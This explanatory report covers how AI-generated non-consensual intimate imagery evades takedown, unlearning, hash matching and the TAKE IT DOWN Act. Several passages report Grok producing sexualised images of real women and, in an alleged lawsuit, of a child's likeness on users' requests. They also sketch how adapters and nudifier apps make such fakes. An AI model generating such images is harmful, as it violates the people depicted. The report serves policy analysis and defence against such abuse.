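# Removing content that AI models can regenerate: takedown, unlearning, and orders against models

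## How removed content comes back from a model

The usual legal and technical response to harmful material online is to remove it. Someone reports an item, and its host deletes it. People have used this procedure for decades against pirated music, leaked documents and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person, authentic or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. But a generative AI model is a program that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request, and deleting one of its outputs leaves it able to produce another. Legislators, courts and engineers have therefore tried remedies that act on the model itself, on the people who hold copies of it, or on the companies that offer it to the public.

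The case of the actor Joanne Chew shows the difficulty. In 2024 she discovered that a man who went by "Ron" was putting her face into pornographic videos and posting them under her full name. By her account, one of his albums held more than 2,000 items at one point. According to 404 Media's *I Want to Make You Immortal*, he emptied his YouTube channel that August, and in September he told her on Instagram that he had taken everything down and would not do it again. He then sent her a barrage of private messages that mixed apologies with threats, and the same day he uploaded a new video of her to a pornography site.

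Some of the material Chew faced afterwards consisted of old files that other users had saved and were reposting by December. Takedown notices eventually cleared much of it. Victims faced this problem long before generative AI. Noelle Martin, an Australian, found fake pornography of herself around 2013 and spent years writing to websites. Some never answered; others, as Fortune (2023) reported, took the material down, but Martin soon found it up again. A platform can compare a reposted file with the earlier posting because both show the same picture. But a newly generated picture may show the same woman in the same kind of scene and still match nothing that anyone has reported.

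### Weights, prompts and adapters

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. After enough repetitions, the weights together encode a great deal about the examples, but not in a form a person can read. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that an administrator can look up and erase a record in a database, but nobody can cleanly locate one training example among a model's weights.

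Most of the image generators that matter here are diffusion models. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, describe the principle briefly: the training process adds noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the damage. In more detail, the training program takes a captioned picture x and mixes it with random noise ε to get

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a is a number between 0 and 1. When a is close to 1 the picture is almost clean, and when a is close to 0 it is almost pure static. The model receives x′, the value of a and the caption, and has to estimate ε. The program then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

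To make a picture, a user types a prompt describing it. The software starts with pure static. The model estimates which part of the static is noise, as if a picture matching the prompt lay underneath, and the software subtracts a little of that estimated noise. These steps repeat, typically a few dozen times, until a picture is left. The picture comes from the model's estimates, guided by the prompt, and was never in the static. Different starting static produces a different picture, so the same prompt can produce any number of different files. Some generators work differently. OpenAI's first DALL-E, in 2021, built images piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. But these generators also produce outputs from weights and a prompt.

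A base model is a general-purpose model of this sort as its developer first trains it. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and fine-tunes the model on photographs of cows. Changing all the weights takes a lot of memory and computing time, and few people fine-tuned image models until a less demanding method spread.

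That method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Suppose one layer of the model holds a grid W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin grids, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000). When the model runs, the layer uses W + BA in place of W. The two thin grids hold 16,000 numbers in total, or 1.6% of the million in W. The adapter is a small file that does nothing alone but lets a compatible base model generate a new subject, such as one person's face. Hawkins and colleagues report that making one can take as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and about 15 minutes.

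Whoever holds a model's weights can control how it is used. The operator of a hosted service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, keeps the weights on its own machines. Users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, so every prompt and uploaded photo passes through the operator's systems. The operator can refuse a request, close an account, or replace the model overnight. An open-weight model is one that users can download. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, are the best-known open-weight image models. After downloading a model, users can fine-tune it, attach adapters, or run it without its original filter, all without involving the developer, who cannot recall the copy.

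The two arrangements overlap in practice, because anyone can put an open-weight model on a server and sell access to it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a multi-million-dollar trade in "nudifier" apps, which require no technical knowledge. The customer uploads someone's photo, for instance from a school yearbook, and within minutes has a version that shows the person undressed. A regulator or a court may be able to find the operator of such an app, whereas a model on a private computer has no operator other than its user.

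### What removal takes for granted

Deletion as a remedy assumes that harmful content exists in a finite number of copies, that someone can find each copy, and that whoever controls it can delete it. Each assumption is less reliable when a model can generate the content again.

A model can produce more images and videos of someone than one person can report item by item. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July on a lawsuit alleging that a man used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos of his stepdaughter from a single photograph, taken when she was about 11. The alleged figure is extreme, but the problem also arises with smaller numbers. Evie, a 22-year-old photographer, said in The Independent's *I feel violated and dehumanised after X's Grok AI stripped me naked* that more than 100 sexualised images of her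 had reached her in less than a week. Each one is a separate file, and whoever made it can generate another within seconds.

Finding the items is harder still when they never appear in public. *Put Her In A Bikini* (Rizwan, 2026) describes the case of an Indian woman it calls Nisha, whose only photograph of herself on the social network X was her profile picture. In January 2026 another user had Grok, which is built into X, turn it into a sexualised image and posted that under her comment. X took a day to answer her complaint and said the image broke no rules. Nisha then wrote to the man from a second account and asked him to delete it. He sent her further altered versions, and at least three newly created accounts also began sending new ones to her inbox. Someone had made these with Grok in private, so no stranger or search engine could have found them. The image she had reported stayed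 up for nearly 48 hours, until the man deleted it himself.

Nisha never learned whether she was dealing with one person or a group. Cases like hers are not limited to X. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of American school pupils and teachers, which found that AI-generated NCII was commonly shared through direct messages, texts and email, as well as public posts.

Even public traces can disappear quickly. Over ten minutes on 2 January 2026, Reuters counted 102 public requests asking Grok to put people into bikinis (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026). Most of those requests were gone from X within 90 minutes. When Rizwan went through the posts of the man who had targeted Nisha, the altered pictures of at least five other women were no longer visible, but anyone could still read and reuse the prompts that had asked for them.

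The last assumption, that someone within reach controls each copy, also fails. A platform can control its own servers, but not the photo a harasser has saved, the adapter on a home computer or the wish to make another picture. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, protested on X after users had Grok alter a photo taken by her fiancé to show her nearly nude. Reuters reported that copycats responded by asking Grok for more explicit versions. The only image they needed was the original photo, an ordinary picture of her in a red dress with her cat, which no rule on intimate imagery would have covered.

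### Four routes back

Removed content can come back from a model in four ways, depending on whether the missing information comes from the training data, the model's general knowledge, the user's own file, or an adapter.

In the simplest case, the model has memorised a work and reproduces it. Useful models mostly learn general patterns, but Bogen and colleagues note that they also memorise part of their training data exactly or almost exactly. A user who asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a famous song may get them as published. The output is a copy in the everyday sense, and a rights holder can compare it with the original, even though nobody can locate the work in the model's weights.

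Far more often, the model combines things it learned separately into an output that was in no training set. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer might remove every copyrighted picture of the character before training and still end up with a model that can draw something very like him, because deleting training data does not by itself control outputs. Similarly, a model trained on many clothed photographs of a film star and many nudes of other people can produce a nude of the film star, although no such photograph exists.

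The limits of composition depend on the training data. An early study of DeepNude, an "undressing" program from 2019, found that it could not produce images of men because its training set contained only women. Filtering training data may not be enough to prevent harmful output, however. Ding and colleagues, who recount the DeepNude finding, also cite research in which models could generate child sexual abuse material even after their training data had been filtered.

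A model has usually learned nothing about a private person, or too little to produce her likeness from her name. This gives her little protection, because a user can supply a photo or recording of her. Nisha's harasser gave Grok her profile picture and a five-word instruction. A diffusion model can edit such a photo by adding only enough noise that the face and pose survive, then removing the noise under the new prompt. Other editing models take the photo as input alongside the text. Voice cloning works similarly, using a recording of the person and a new script. The model contributes only a general ability to render bodies, fabric or speech, so erasing the person from it would not prevent these outputs.

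The remaining route is to add the person by fine-tuning. An adapter trained on a couple of dozen photographs lets a user type a name and get that person in any setting, without uploading a photo each time. Hawkins and colleagues found adapters on public model collections for people ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had downloaded these files almost 15 million times. People who cannot make what they want may be able to pay someone who can. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that users of Civitai, the largest collection of such adapters, could post "bounties", which are paid requests for particular kinds of AI-generated media, and reward the winning entries in a virtual currency named buzz. The two sample requests reproduced in the paper included reference images.

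A fake nude of an actor could come from a base model that can reproduce her face, from an adapter, or from an uploaded film still, and a moderator often cannot tell which from the file alone. The moderator rarely needs to know the source to take that file down, but preventing the next one depends on it, because a change that stops the base model from reproducing her face still leaves the adapter and the upload available.

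### Where a remedy can act

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into eleven categories, from training datasets and models through distribution channels, search engines and app stores to payment processors. They argue that campaigns and laws each target one category, often in vague terms, so when one image, model or app disappears, another soon replaces it. A coarser division is enough for discussing regeneration, starting with the finished item and working back to the people who made the tool.

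| Point of action | What is there | Who can act | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One image, clip, song or text | The platform that hosts it, or the person who posted it | Removal on notice; matching of later uploads |
| Site | A website that shares outputs, or a collection of models and adapters | Its operator, and the firms that supply it with hosting or payments | Closure, or deletion of listings |
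| Weights file | A base model or adapter | Whoever holds a copy | Unlearning of a person or work; destruction of the file |
| Service | A model running behind a website or app | The operator | Filters on prompts, uploads and outputs |
| Developer | The company or person who trains a model or offers a tool | Courts, regulators and legislatures | Orders to destroy a model; bans on offering a capability |

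The sections that follow test each of these points against the four routes.

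## How well removal on request works

Removal on notice is the simplest remedy, but until recently US platforms had no federal duty to remove an adult's intimate image on request, unless the sender could present the request as a copyright complaint. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, changed this. It makes publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) online a crime under certain conditions. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure, so their duties began on 19 May 2026.

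### From request to removal

The duties apply to "covered platforms", which are websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly give users a place to share their own material, including messages. They also apply to any site that publishes NCII as a regular part of its business. Congress left out email, broadband providers and most sites whose operators choose the content, such as a news site with a comment section.

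Only the person shown, or someone they have authorised, can make a valid request. A stranger can still flag the picture, but that does not start the platform's legal time limit for removal. The request must be in writing and carry a physical or electronic signature, but Congress did not require an identity document. It must also include enough information for the platform to find the item, a way to contact the sender, and a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the item is non-consensual, with any relevant details.

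Once a valid request arrives, the platform must remove the item as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, says in its guidance for businesses that the person making the request does not have to report those copies. The law firm Orrick considers the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear (*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

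The Act's limit to "identical" copies matters more for a victim of generated images. If a harasser runs the same photo and prompt through a model again, the model produces a new picture, and the victim has to send a new request, which starts a new 48-hour deadline for removal. Image-matching software can catch some altered copies of a removed picture, but the Act does not require platforms to look for them.

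The duty applies to fake nudes made by any of the four routes, but it covers only visual depictions. Under the Act's wording, a woman could demand that a site delete explicit sample pictures from an adapter's download page, but probably not the adapter itself.

Some sexualised pictures may fall outside the Act too. Its definition of an intimate depiction, which Congress borrowed from a 2022 statute, covers nudity and sexual acts. A picture altered to put a clothed woman in a bikini, like the ones that X users requested from Grok in January 2026, would probably not qualify.

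### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC enforces the removal duties and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. For these duties, Congress extended the agency's authority to non-profit organisations, which it cannot normally pursue.

About a week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to large technology companies to remind them of the law. *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026) names 15 of them, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. On 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore a removal request or offer no way to make one.

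The next day, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each company was a covered platform and had failed to comply, for instance by giving people no way to request removal. They said this was not a formal finding and gave each company 48 hours to contact them about its plans.

These letters extend notice and removal to a business it fits badly. A nudify company could comply by adding a request form and deleting any published picture that a victim reports. Its customer would still have the victim's photo and could generate another picture. The Act also may not cover every such company. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard University review by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, argues that the definition of a covered platform leaves unclear what the Act requires of AI companies that build generation tools but do not present themselves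 as hosts of user content.

Since then the FTC's public activity has mostly been outreach. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what to do when 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply. In October the agency announced an event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have published a count of complaints or announced a case against any platform under the removal duties. Federal prosecutors in New York had announced two arrests by June, according to Orrick, but those were of individuals.

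### Removal rates before the Act

The best evidence on whether platforms act on requests dates from 2024, before the removal duties existed. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X. They used an image generator to create nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked with face recognition and reverse image search that the faces matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

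The researchers then reported every post through X's forms, in the name of the woman shown. For 25 posts, they claimed that she held the copyright in the photo. For the other 25, they used the form for non-consensual nudity and wrote that she was the person in the photo. Both messages also said that she did not consent to the posting and wanted the picture removed immediately.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the nudity group, it removed nothing during the three weeks of observation, and the accounts faced no consequences.

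The researchers attribute the gap to the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 obliges US platforms to respond to copyright notices, whereas X's ban on non-consensual nudity was only company policy. That seems the most likely explanation, but the study's design doesn't rule out others. X's nudity form requires an official identity document, and an invented woman has no genuine one. X also permits consensual nudity, so its staff may find it harder to judge a complaint about consent than one about ownership. The 50 reports also amount to fewer than 50 separate tests, because X seems to have handled some as a batch, removing all the copyright-reported pictures of one woman within minutes of each other.

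In a pretest, the team posted the same picture twice and reported one copy for copyright infringement. The other copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both. The Take It Down Act's rule on identical copies targets this failure.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law, however quickly X responds to copyright notices. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, who may be the abuser. A victim who files a notice must give her name and address, which X passes to the person who posted the picture.

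Copyright notices work less well across the web than they did on X. In *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 1,564 removal requests concerning intimate images, which listed 70,502 web addresses. The requests came from Lumen, an archive at Harvard to which Google and some other companies send copies of the removal requests they receive. For up to 50 addresses per request, the researchers checked daily whether the page still worked and whether Google still listed it.

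| | Within 48 hours of the request | Within 61 days |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the website | 4% | 47% |
| Delisted by Google | 10–12% | Almost all |

Google took a median of 11.7 days to delist a page. More than half of the pages were still online at the end.

These figures are best read as showing how long such pages survive after someone asks a large intermediary for help. The 4% figure does not show that websites ignored 96% of the notices they received, because the archive mostly contains requests to companies such as Google, and the researchers could not see whether or when anyone had also written to the website itself. A site may never have heard from the victim, or may have ignored her for months before she turned to Google. The figures also mainly describe performers whose paid content others had copied. Only 50 of the 1,564 requests concerned private images, and the rest were commercial.

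X removed reported content in a day, while many websites had not done so after two months, although both groups of reports relied on copyright law. One reason is probably the kind of site. In a larger set of requests from 2012 to 2024, the sites people most often reported for private images were small ones, not major platforms. Many sites also operate outside the United States, where a notice under US law carries little threat.

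The new Act has the same problem. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes a site that appears to honour neither copyright notices nor Take It Down requests and to offer no formal way to request removal. Another site in the study seems to comply, and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material.

### What is known since the Act

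Researchers have examined the reporting procedures since shortly before the deadline, but nobody seems to have repeated the X audit or published a removal rate for any platform under the new law.

Indicator, a news outlet that covers online deception, reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report synthetic intimate images on every one except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that mentions the Act by name. Other routes were harder to find. Bluesky put deepfake nudes under "Adult content" and required people to log in before reporting. The login requirement is an obstacle for people who appear in pictures on a platform they have never joined. The FTC's guidance asks companies to consider how people without an account can submit a request.

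Victims who look for the forms outside the apps may have trouble finding them. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results.

Harlan and colleagues walked through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. Most left reported content visible until they had reviewed it. None of the seven defined consent in its guidelines. X's rules still referred to pictures that were "taken or appear to be taken" without consent, which describes hidden-camera photos better than AI-generated images.

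Neither review measured whether anything came down. A company can publish a clear form and ignore the reports it receives, as X did with the nudity reports in 2024. The Act gives those reports legal backing similar to what copyright notices already had, so X may well handle them faster now. But Congress did not require platforms to publish figures on the requests they receive, and confirming any improvement would take such figures or a new audit.

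### Speed and discovery

Suppose the Act works exactly as Congress intended and every platform removes every reported item in time. How much that helps depends on how fast new items appear and how many of them the victim finds. A simple formula, with invented numbers for illustration, makes the relationship clear:

items online = new items per day × average days each item stays online

If a harasser posts 10 new pictures a day and each stays up for 60 days, 600 pictures are online at any moment. If faster removal cuts the time each picture stays up to 2 days, the total falls to 20.

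But the harasser still posts 3,650 pictures a year, and someone must send a notice for each. At ten minutes per notice, that takes about 600 hours a year. The rule on identical copies doesn't reduce this work, because each picture is new.

The calculation also assumes that the victim finds every picture as soon as it is posted. The Act's 48 hours run from her request, not from the posting. If she takes ten days on average to find a picture, it stays up for 12 days, and 120 are online at any one time.

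Some pictures she will never find. Suppose she misses half of them, and each of those stays up for a year. The 5 pictures a day that she finds add 5 × 2 = 10 to the total. The 5 a day that she misses add 5 × 365 = 1,825. So 1,835 pictures are online even though platforms meet the deadline every time. Other combinations work out as follows:

| Share of pictures she finds | Found pictures stay up 60 days | Found pictures stay up 2 days |
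|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 20 |
| Nine in ten | 905 | 383 |
| Half | 2,125 | 1,835 |

If she finds only half of the pictures, cutting removal time from 60 days to 2 reduces the total by 290. If she instead finds nine in ten and removal still takes 60 days, the total falls by 1,220. So once a substantial share of the pictures goes unfound, finding more of them matters more than removing them faster.

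That result depends on how long unfound pictures stay up. If the sites deleted everything after ten days anyway, the total with half unfound would be 60 rather than 1,835. Posts on the message board 4chan may disappear before anyone processes a removal request. Finding pictures matters most on sites that keep their pages up for years, such as pornography sites and forum archives.

The Act leaves the victim to find the content herself. According to Harlan and colleagues, each search forces her to look at the abuse again, and her clicks may signal to a platform that the content is popular. If an abusive partner has installed spyware on her phone, her searches may alert him. She also cannot search private groups or disappearing messages, where much synthetic material circulates, according to Indicator.

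A victim's efforts to remove pictures may also affect how many new ones appear each day. Harlan and colleagues warn that perpetrators who notice these efforts can quickly generate and post new variants, much as copycats reacted to Julie Yukari's protest. Account suspensions and criminal charges could reduce the number of new pictures, but nobody has measured either effect.

### Why removal still helps

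One weakness of counting items is that it gives a forgotten file on page 40 of a forum the same weight as the first search result for a woman's name. A victim's greatest fear is often that an employer, a relative or a new acquaintance will come across the pictures. Removing or delisting a few prominent items may protect her from that even if hundreds of obscure ones remain.

The figures on Google partly support this argument. By the end of the 61 days, Google had delisted almost every reported page, while the websites had taken down less than half. A victim can therefore make content much harder to find even when the site hosting it ignores her, because Google controls its own search results. But delisting leaves the page online, and anyone with the link can still open it and use the picture to make more.

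The case for fast removal is that attention fades quickly. In *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei and colleagues argue that much of the harm comes in the first hours, citing research that online information often reaches saturation within 30 hours and that popular Twitter hashtags lose attention after about 17. On that evidence, a platform could meet a 48-hour limit and still leave a picture up through the period when most people see it. The researchers did not test how much harm quick removal prevents, and their audit of X could not show this because the posts averaged only eight views in three weeks.

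Removal also matters to many victims regardless of how many people see the images. Harlan and colleagues describe swift removal as survivors' most urgent priority, and write that uncertainty about where the images are can leave people feeling exposed long after the first posting. A victim who gets a picture deleted regains some control over it. It is unclear how much that relieves her distress when new material keeps arriving, as it did for Joanne Chew.

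### Wrongful removal

A procedure that removes content quickly on one person's word can also remove lawful content. Jess Miers, a legal scholar, accepts that NCII is a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025).

Platforms have a financial incentive to remove pictures that may be lawful. Suppose a moderator receives a request about a picture that may well be lawful, and estimates a 1% chance that leaving it up will lead to a full penalty. The expected cost is 0.01 × $53,088, or about $531, far more than a single post is usually worth to a platform. Deleting it costs almost nothing, and the Act shields the company from claims over a good-faith removal even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The calculation is illustrative, and the real risk may be smaller because no penalties have been announced so far, but deletion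 would still be cheaper at much lower odds. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that the fines give platforms reason to "take anything that comes down the complaint line".

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, described the result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never". Pfefferkorn expects people to target trans users, sex workers who post consensual content, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump gave some basis for the last concern when he told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

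The criticism comes from victim advocates as well as groups that put free expression first. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for NCII victims, objected that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse". It also pointed out that people may have no legal recourse against a platform that removes their lawful posts.

Under the Act, a valid request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, which may discourage some casual abuse. Platforms are also immune for removals only where unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts or circumstances, so a company that deleted political commentary containing no nudity might not qualify. But these limits help only if someone challenges the removal, and the Act doesn't require an appeals process for posters.

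Harlan and colleagues defend quick removal on different grounds. They argue that leaving real NCII online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful picture. They favour taking an item down as soon as the person shown attests that she did not consent, then checking the claim and restoring the item if the claim fails. They also want a strong right of appeal and regret that Congress did not require one.

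That weighing seems right for most personal pictures, because a lawful nude can be restored a week later but a victim cannot make people forget what they have seen. It is less convincing when a post's value depends on its timing, as with a political image days before an election, or when a performer's income depends on keeping the post online. Appeals would serve those posters better if platforms had to decide them quickly too, and this need not expose victims if the disputed item stays offline during the review.

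## Matching new uploads against removed content

Victims who rely on removal requests have to find every new posting themselves. A platform can do part of this work by storing a short code for each picture it removes and checking new uploads against the stored codes. The Take It Down Act's rule on identical copies requires a modest version of this, and courts in Europe and India have ordered platforms to do more. The effectiveness of any such duty depends on what the software treats as a match.

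### From picture to hash

A hash is a short code, a kind of fingerprint, that software computes from a file. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes two kinds. Cryptographic hashes identify only exact matches, so changing a single pixel defeats them. Perceptual hashes can also identify pictures that are very similar. Perceptual algorithms include PhotoDNA, from Microsoft, and PDQ, which Facebook made public in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) presents PDQ as a way to tell whether two files are the same or similar without having the original image.

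PDQ turns a picture into a hash in four steps:

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and discards the colour, which leaves one brightness value per pixel.
2. It blurs the result and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 by 64 values. Fine detail mostly disappears, including the small blemishes that compression adds.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to narrow stripes. The software keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns, in a 16 by 16 block.
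4. It finds the median of those 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their 256-bit hashes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, the shorter strings 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two positions, so their distance is 2. The PDQ documentation, as quoted on the software package directory pkg.go.dev, recommends treating pictures as a match when the distance is 31 or less, which is about 12% of the bits.

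That threshold leaves a wide margin. If the hash bits of two unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, the distance would average 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 would be 12 standard deviations below the average, so accidental matches would practically never happen. Real pictures are less random, since many portraits put a bright figure in the middle of a dark background. A nearly blank picture also gives the algorithm little detail to hash. PDQ therefore also computes a quality score, and the pkg.go.dev documentation for *gopdq* (2026), one version of the software, advises discarding hashes that score below 50.

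The same documentation describes PDQ hashes as stable under resizing, compression and minor edits. Cropping or mirroring a picture is more likely to defeat the comparison because it moves the light and dark areas that the hash records. A platform can catch more edited copies by raising the threshold, but it will also match more unrelated pictures. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* treats false matches as the main challenge in checking large amounts of data, and leaves the choice of threshold to whoever runs the system. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), which tested PDQ and several competing algorithms on a million images, found little public evaluation of how well such algorithms match altered copies.

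Matching finds known material in practice. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, offers a matching tool to smaller companies. According to IWF's *Image Intercept*, the tool compared 12,607,541 images and videos with the charity's list in 2025, which led to 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one in 770 files. The match count excludes any altered copies the tool missed.

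### Why a newly generated picture escapes

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's own devices, points out that perceptual hashing can find only files that differ slightly from images it has already processed. The bits in a PDQ hash describe where an image's light and dark areas lie and contain no information about who is in it.

Suppose a platform removes a fake nude of a woman on a bed, and the harasser who generated it runs the same prompt again. The new picture has the same face and a similar bed, but her arm has moved, the window is on the other side and the camera is closer. Its hash will usually differ from the first picture's about as much as the hash of a picture of a different woman in a similar room would. Increasing the distance allowed for a match would not solve this, because the software would start matching other bedroom pictures before it reliably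 caught new ones of her.

Whether hash matching works depends on how the content comes back. If a model has memorised a photograph and reproduces it almost exactly, a hash of the original may catch each output. It will normally miss pictures that a model composes or that someone makes with an adapter. Edits of an uploaded photo fall in between. When Grok edited Nisha's profile picture to show her in a bikini, the pose and background could have stayed much the same, so two edits of that photo might have similar hashes. But the original would have a similar hash too, so a platform that loosened its threshold to catch more of the edits could end up blocking the ordinary photo that she had posted herself.

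Software can also look for a kind of content instead of a known file. *Bugs in our Pockets* contrasts hashing with machine-learning classifiers, which can detect completely new images of the type they were trained on. A nudity classifier could flag every fake in the bedroom example. It would also flag a consenting performer's pictures, because it has no information about who is shown or whether she agreed.

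### Lists that victims can add to

Two free services let people add a picture's hash to a shared list without reporting each post. The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs StopNCII for adults. A user selects the picture on her phone or computer, which computes the hash. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that the hash leaves the device but the picture does not. Participating platforms look for matches and remove those that break their own policies on intimate image abuse.

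SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* reported in late 2025 that the list covered 2 million images, 97% more than in 2024, and that the service had supported over 785,000 cases. Its 17 partners were Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Reddit, Microsoft Bing, Snap, X, Bluesky, Patreon, Bitly, OnlyFans, RedGIFs, PlayHouse, Vivastreet, F2F and Aylo, which owns Pornhub. Telegram and 4chan were not partners.

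Minors can use Take It Down, a service from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) that works in much the same way. It is separate from the later Act of the same name. Facebook, Instagram, OnlyFans, Pornhub and Yubo took part when the service launched in 2023, and TikTok and Snapchat joined later. NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* counts more than 130,000 submissions and 273,000 new hashes in 2025.

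These totals show demand for the services, but neither organisation reports how many uploads were blocked alongside them. So it is hard to tell how much the lists reduce circulation.

A hash list is most useful when many people share the same file, as happened with the old videos of Joanne Chew. A single hash can match those copies on every participating platform. A victim can also submit a hash before anyone posts the picture, such as when a former partner threatens to. Newly generated material is harder to keep up with. StopNCII requires the user to still have the image, according to its home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. A woman who hears that a fake of her is circulating in a private group can't hash a file she has never received, and if the harasser makes ten more, she needs a copy of each.

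Platforms could supply some hashes themselves, so that victims wouldn't have to supply every one. A Meta executive said in SWGfL's announcement that the company would soon begin sharing its hashes of removed intimate images with other companies through StopNCII. A newly generated picture would still go unmatched until someone identified it.

### Matching the person instead of the picture

Face matching deals with new pictures more directly. A neural network converts a face into a list of numbers called a template. It learns in training to give similar templates to photos of the same person and dissimilar ones to photos of different people. The software then measures how far the template of an uploaded face is from that of the enrolled face, much as PDQ counts differing bits. Clothing and background matter little, so a fake can match whether it came from a base model, an adapter or an edited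 photo.

YouTube built a large system of this kind, called likeness detection, with the talent agency CAA. It began as a pilot with selected creators, expanded to a group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and opened in May to all creators aged 18 or over, though not in every country (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). To enrol, a person submits a government identity document and a short selfie video, from which YouTube derives the template. The system scans each new upload once and puts possible matches in a queue for the person to review. It does not scan older videos, so people who enrol after a fake has appeared have to find it themselves.

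The person can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request or leave the video up. YouTube warns that the queue may include genuine footage, such as a clip from the creator's own channel that someone else uploaded. YouTube does not grant every request, and in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* it promises to preserve parody and satire, including of world leaders.

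A likeness claim can now also block a video completely. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object: the person gave explicit consent; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the video was not altered or made with AI; or the person does not appear in it. Better face matching would help only with the last. A match is evidence of identity but not of consent, so YouTube has to ask the person shown and then give the uploader a chance to reply.

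Someone who submits a picture to a hash list such as StopNCII's is in effect objecting to its circulation, and that objection applies to every later match. A face template doesn't record which pictures the person objects to, so if a performer enrols her face on a site where she also sells her own videos, the software will flag both her work and the fakes.

Voices raise a similar problem for music. Content ID, YouTube's older copyright system, compares uploads with recordings that rights holders have registered, so a cloned voice singing a new song may match none of them. In September 2026, YouTube added voice to likeness detection to make its matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December, it began rolling out a separate tool for singing voices, which scans for AI-generated content that simulates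 a participating artist's voice. The artist then chooses whether to request removal (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

Likeness detection covers only one platform, and a site that profits from NCII has little reason to install anything similar. A harasser can also evade it by cropping out the face and putting the victim's name in the caption. Private messages are another gap. *Bugs in our Pockets* notes that hashing and classifiers both need access to unencrypted content. Face matching does too, so on an end-to-end encrypted service, any of these scans would have to run on users' own devices.

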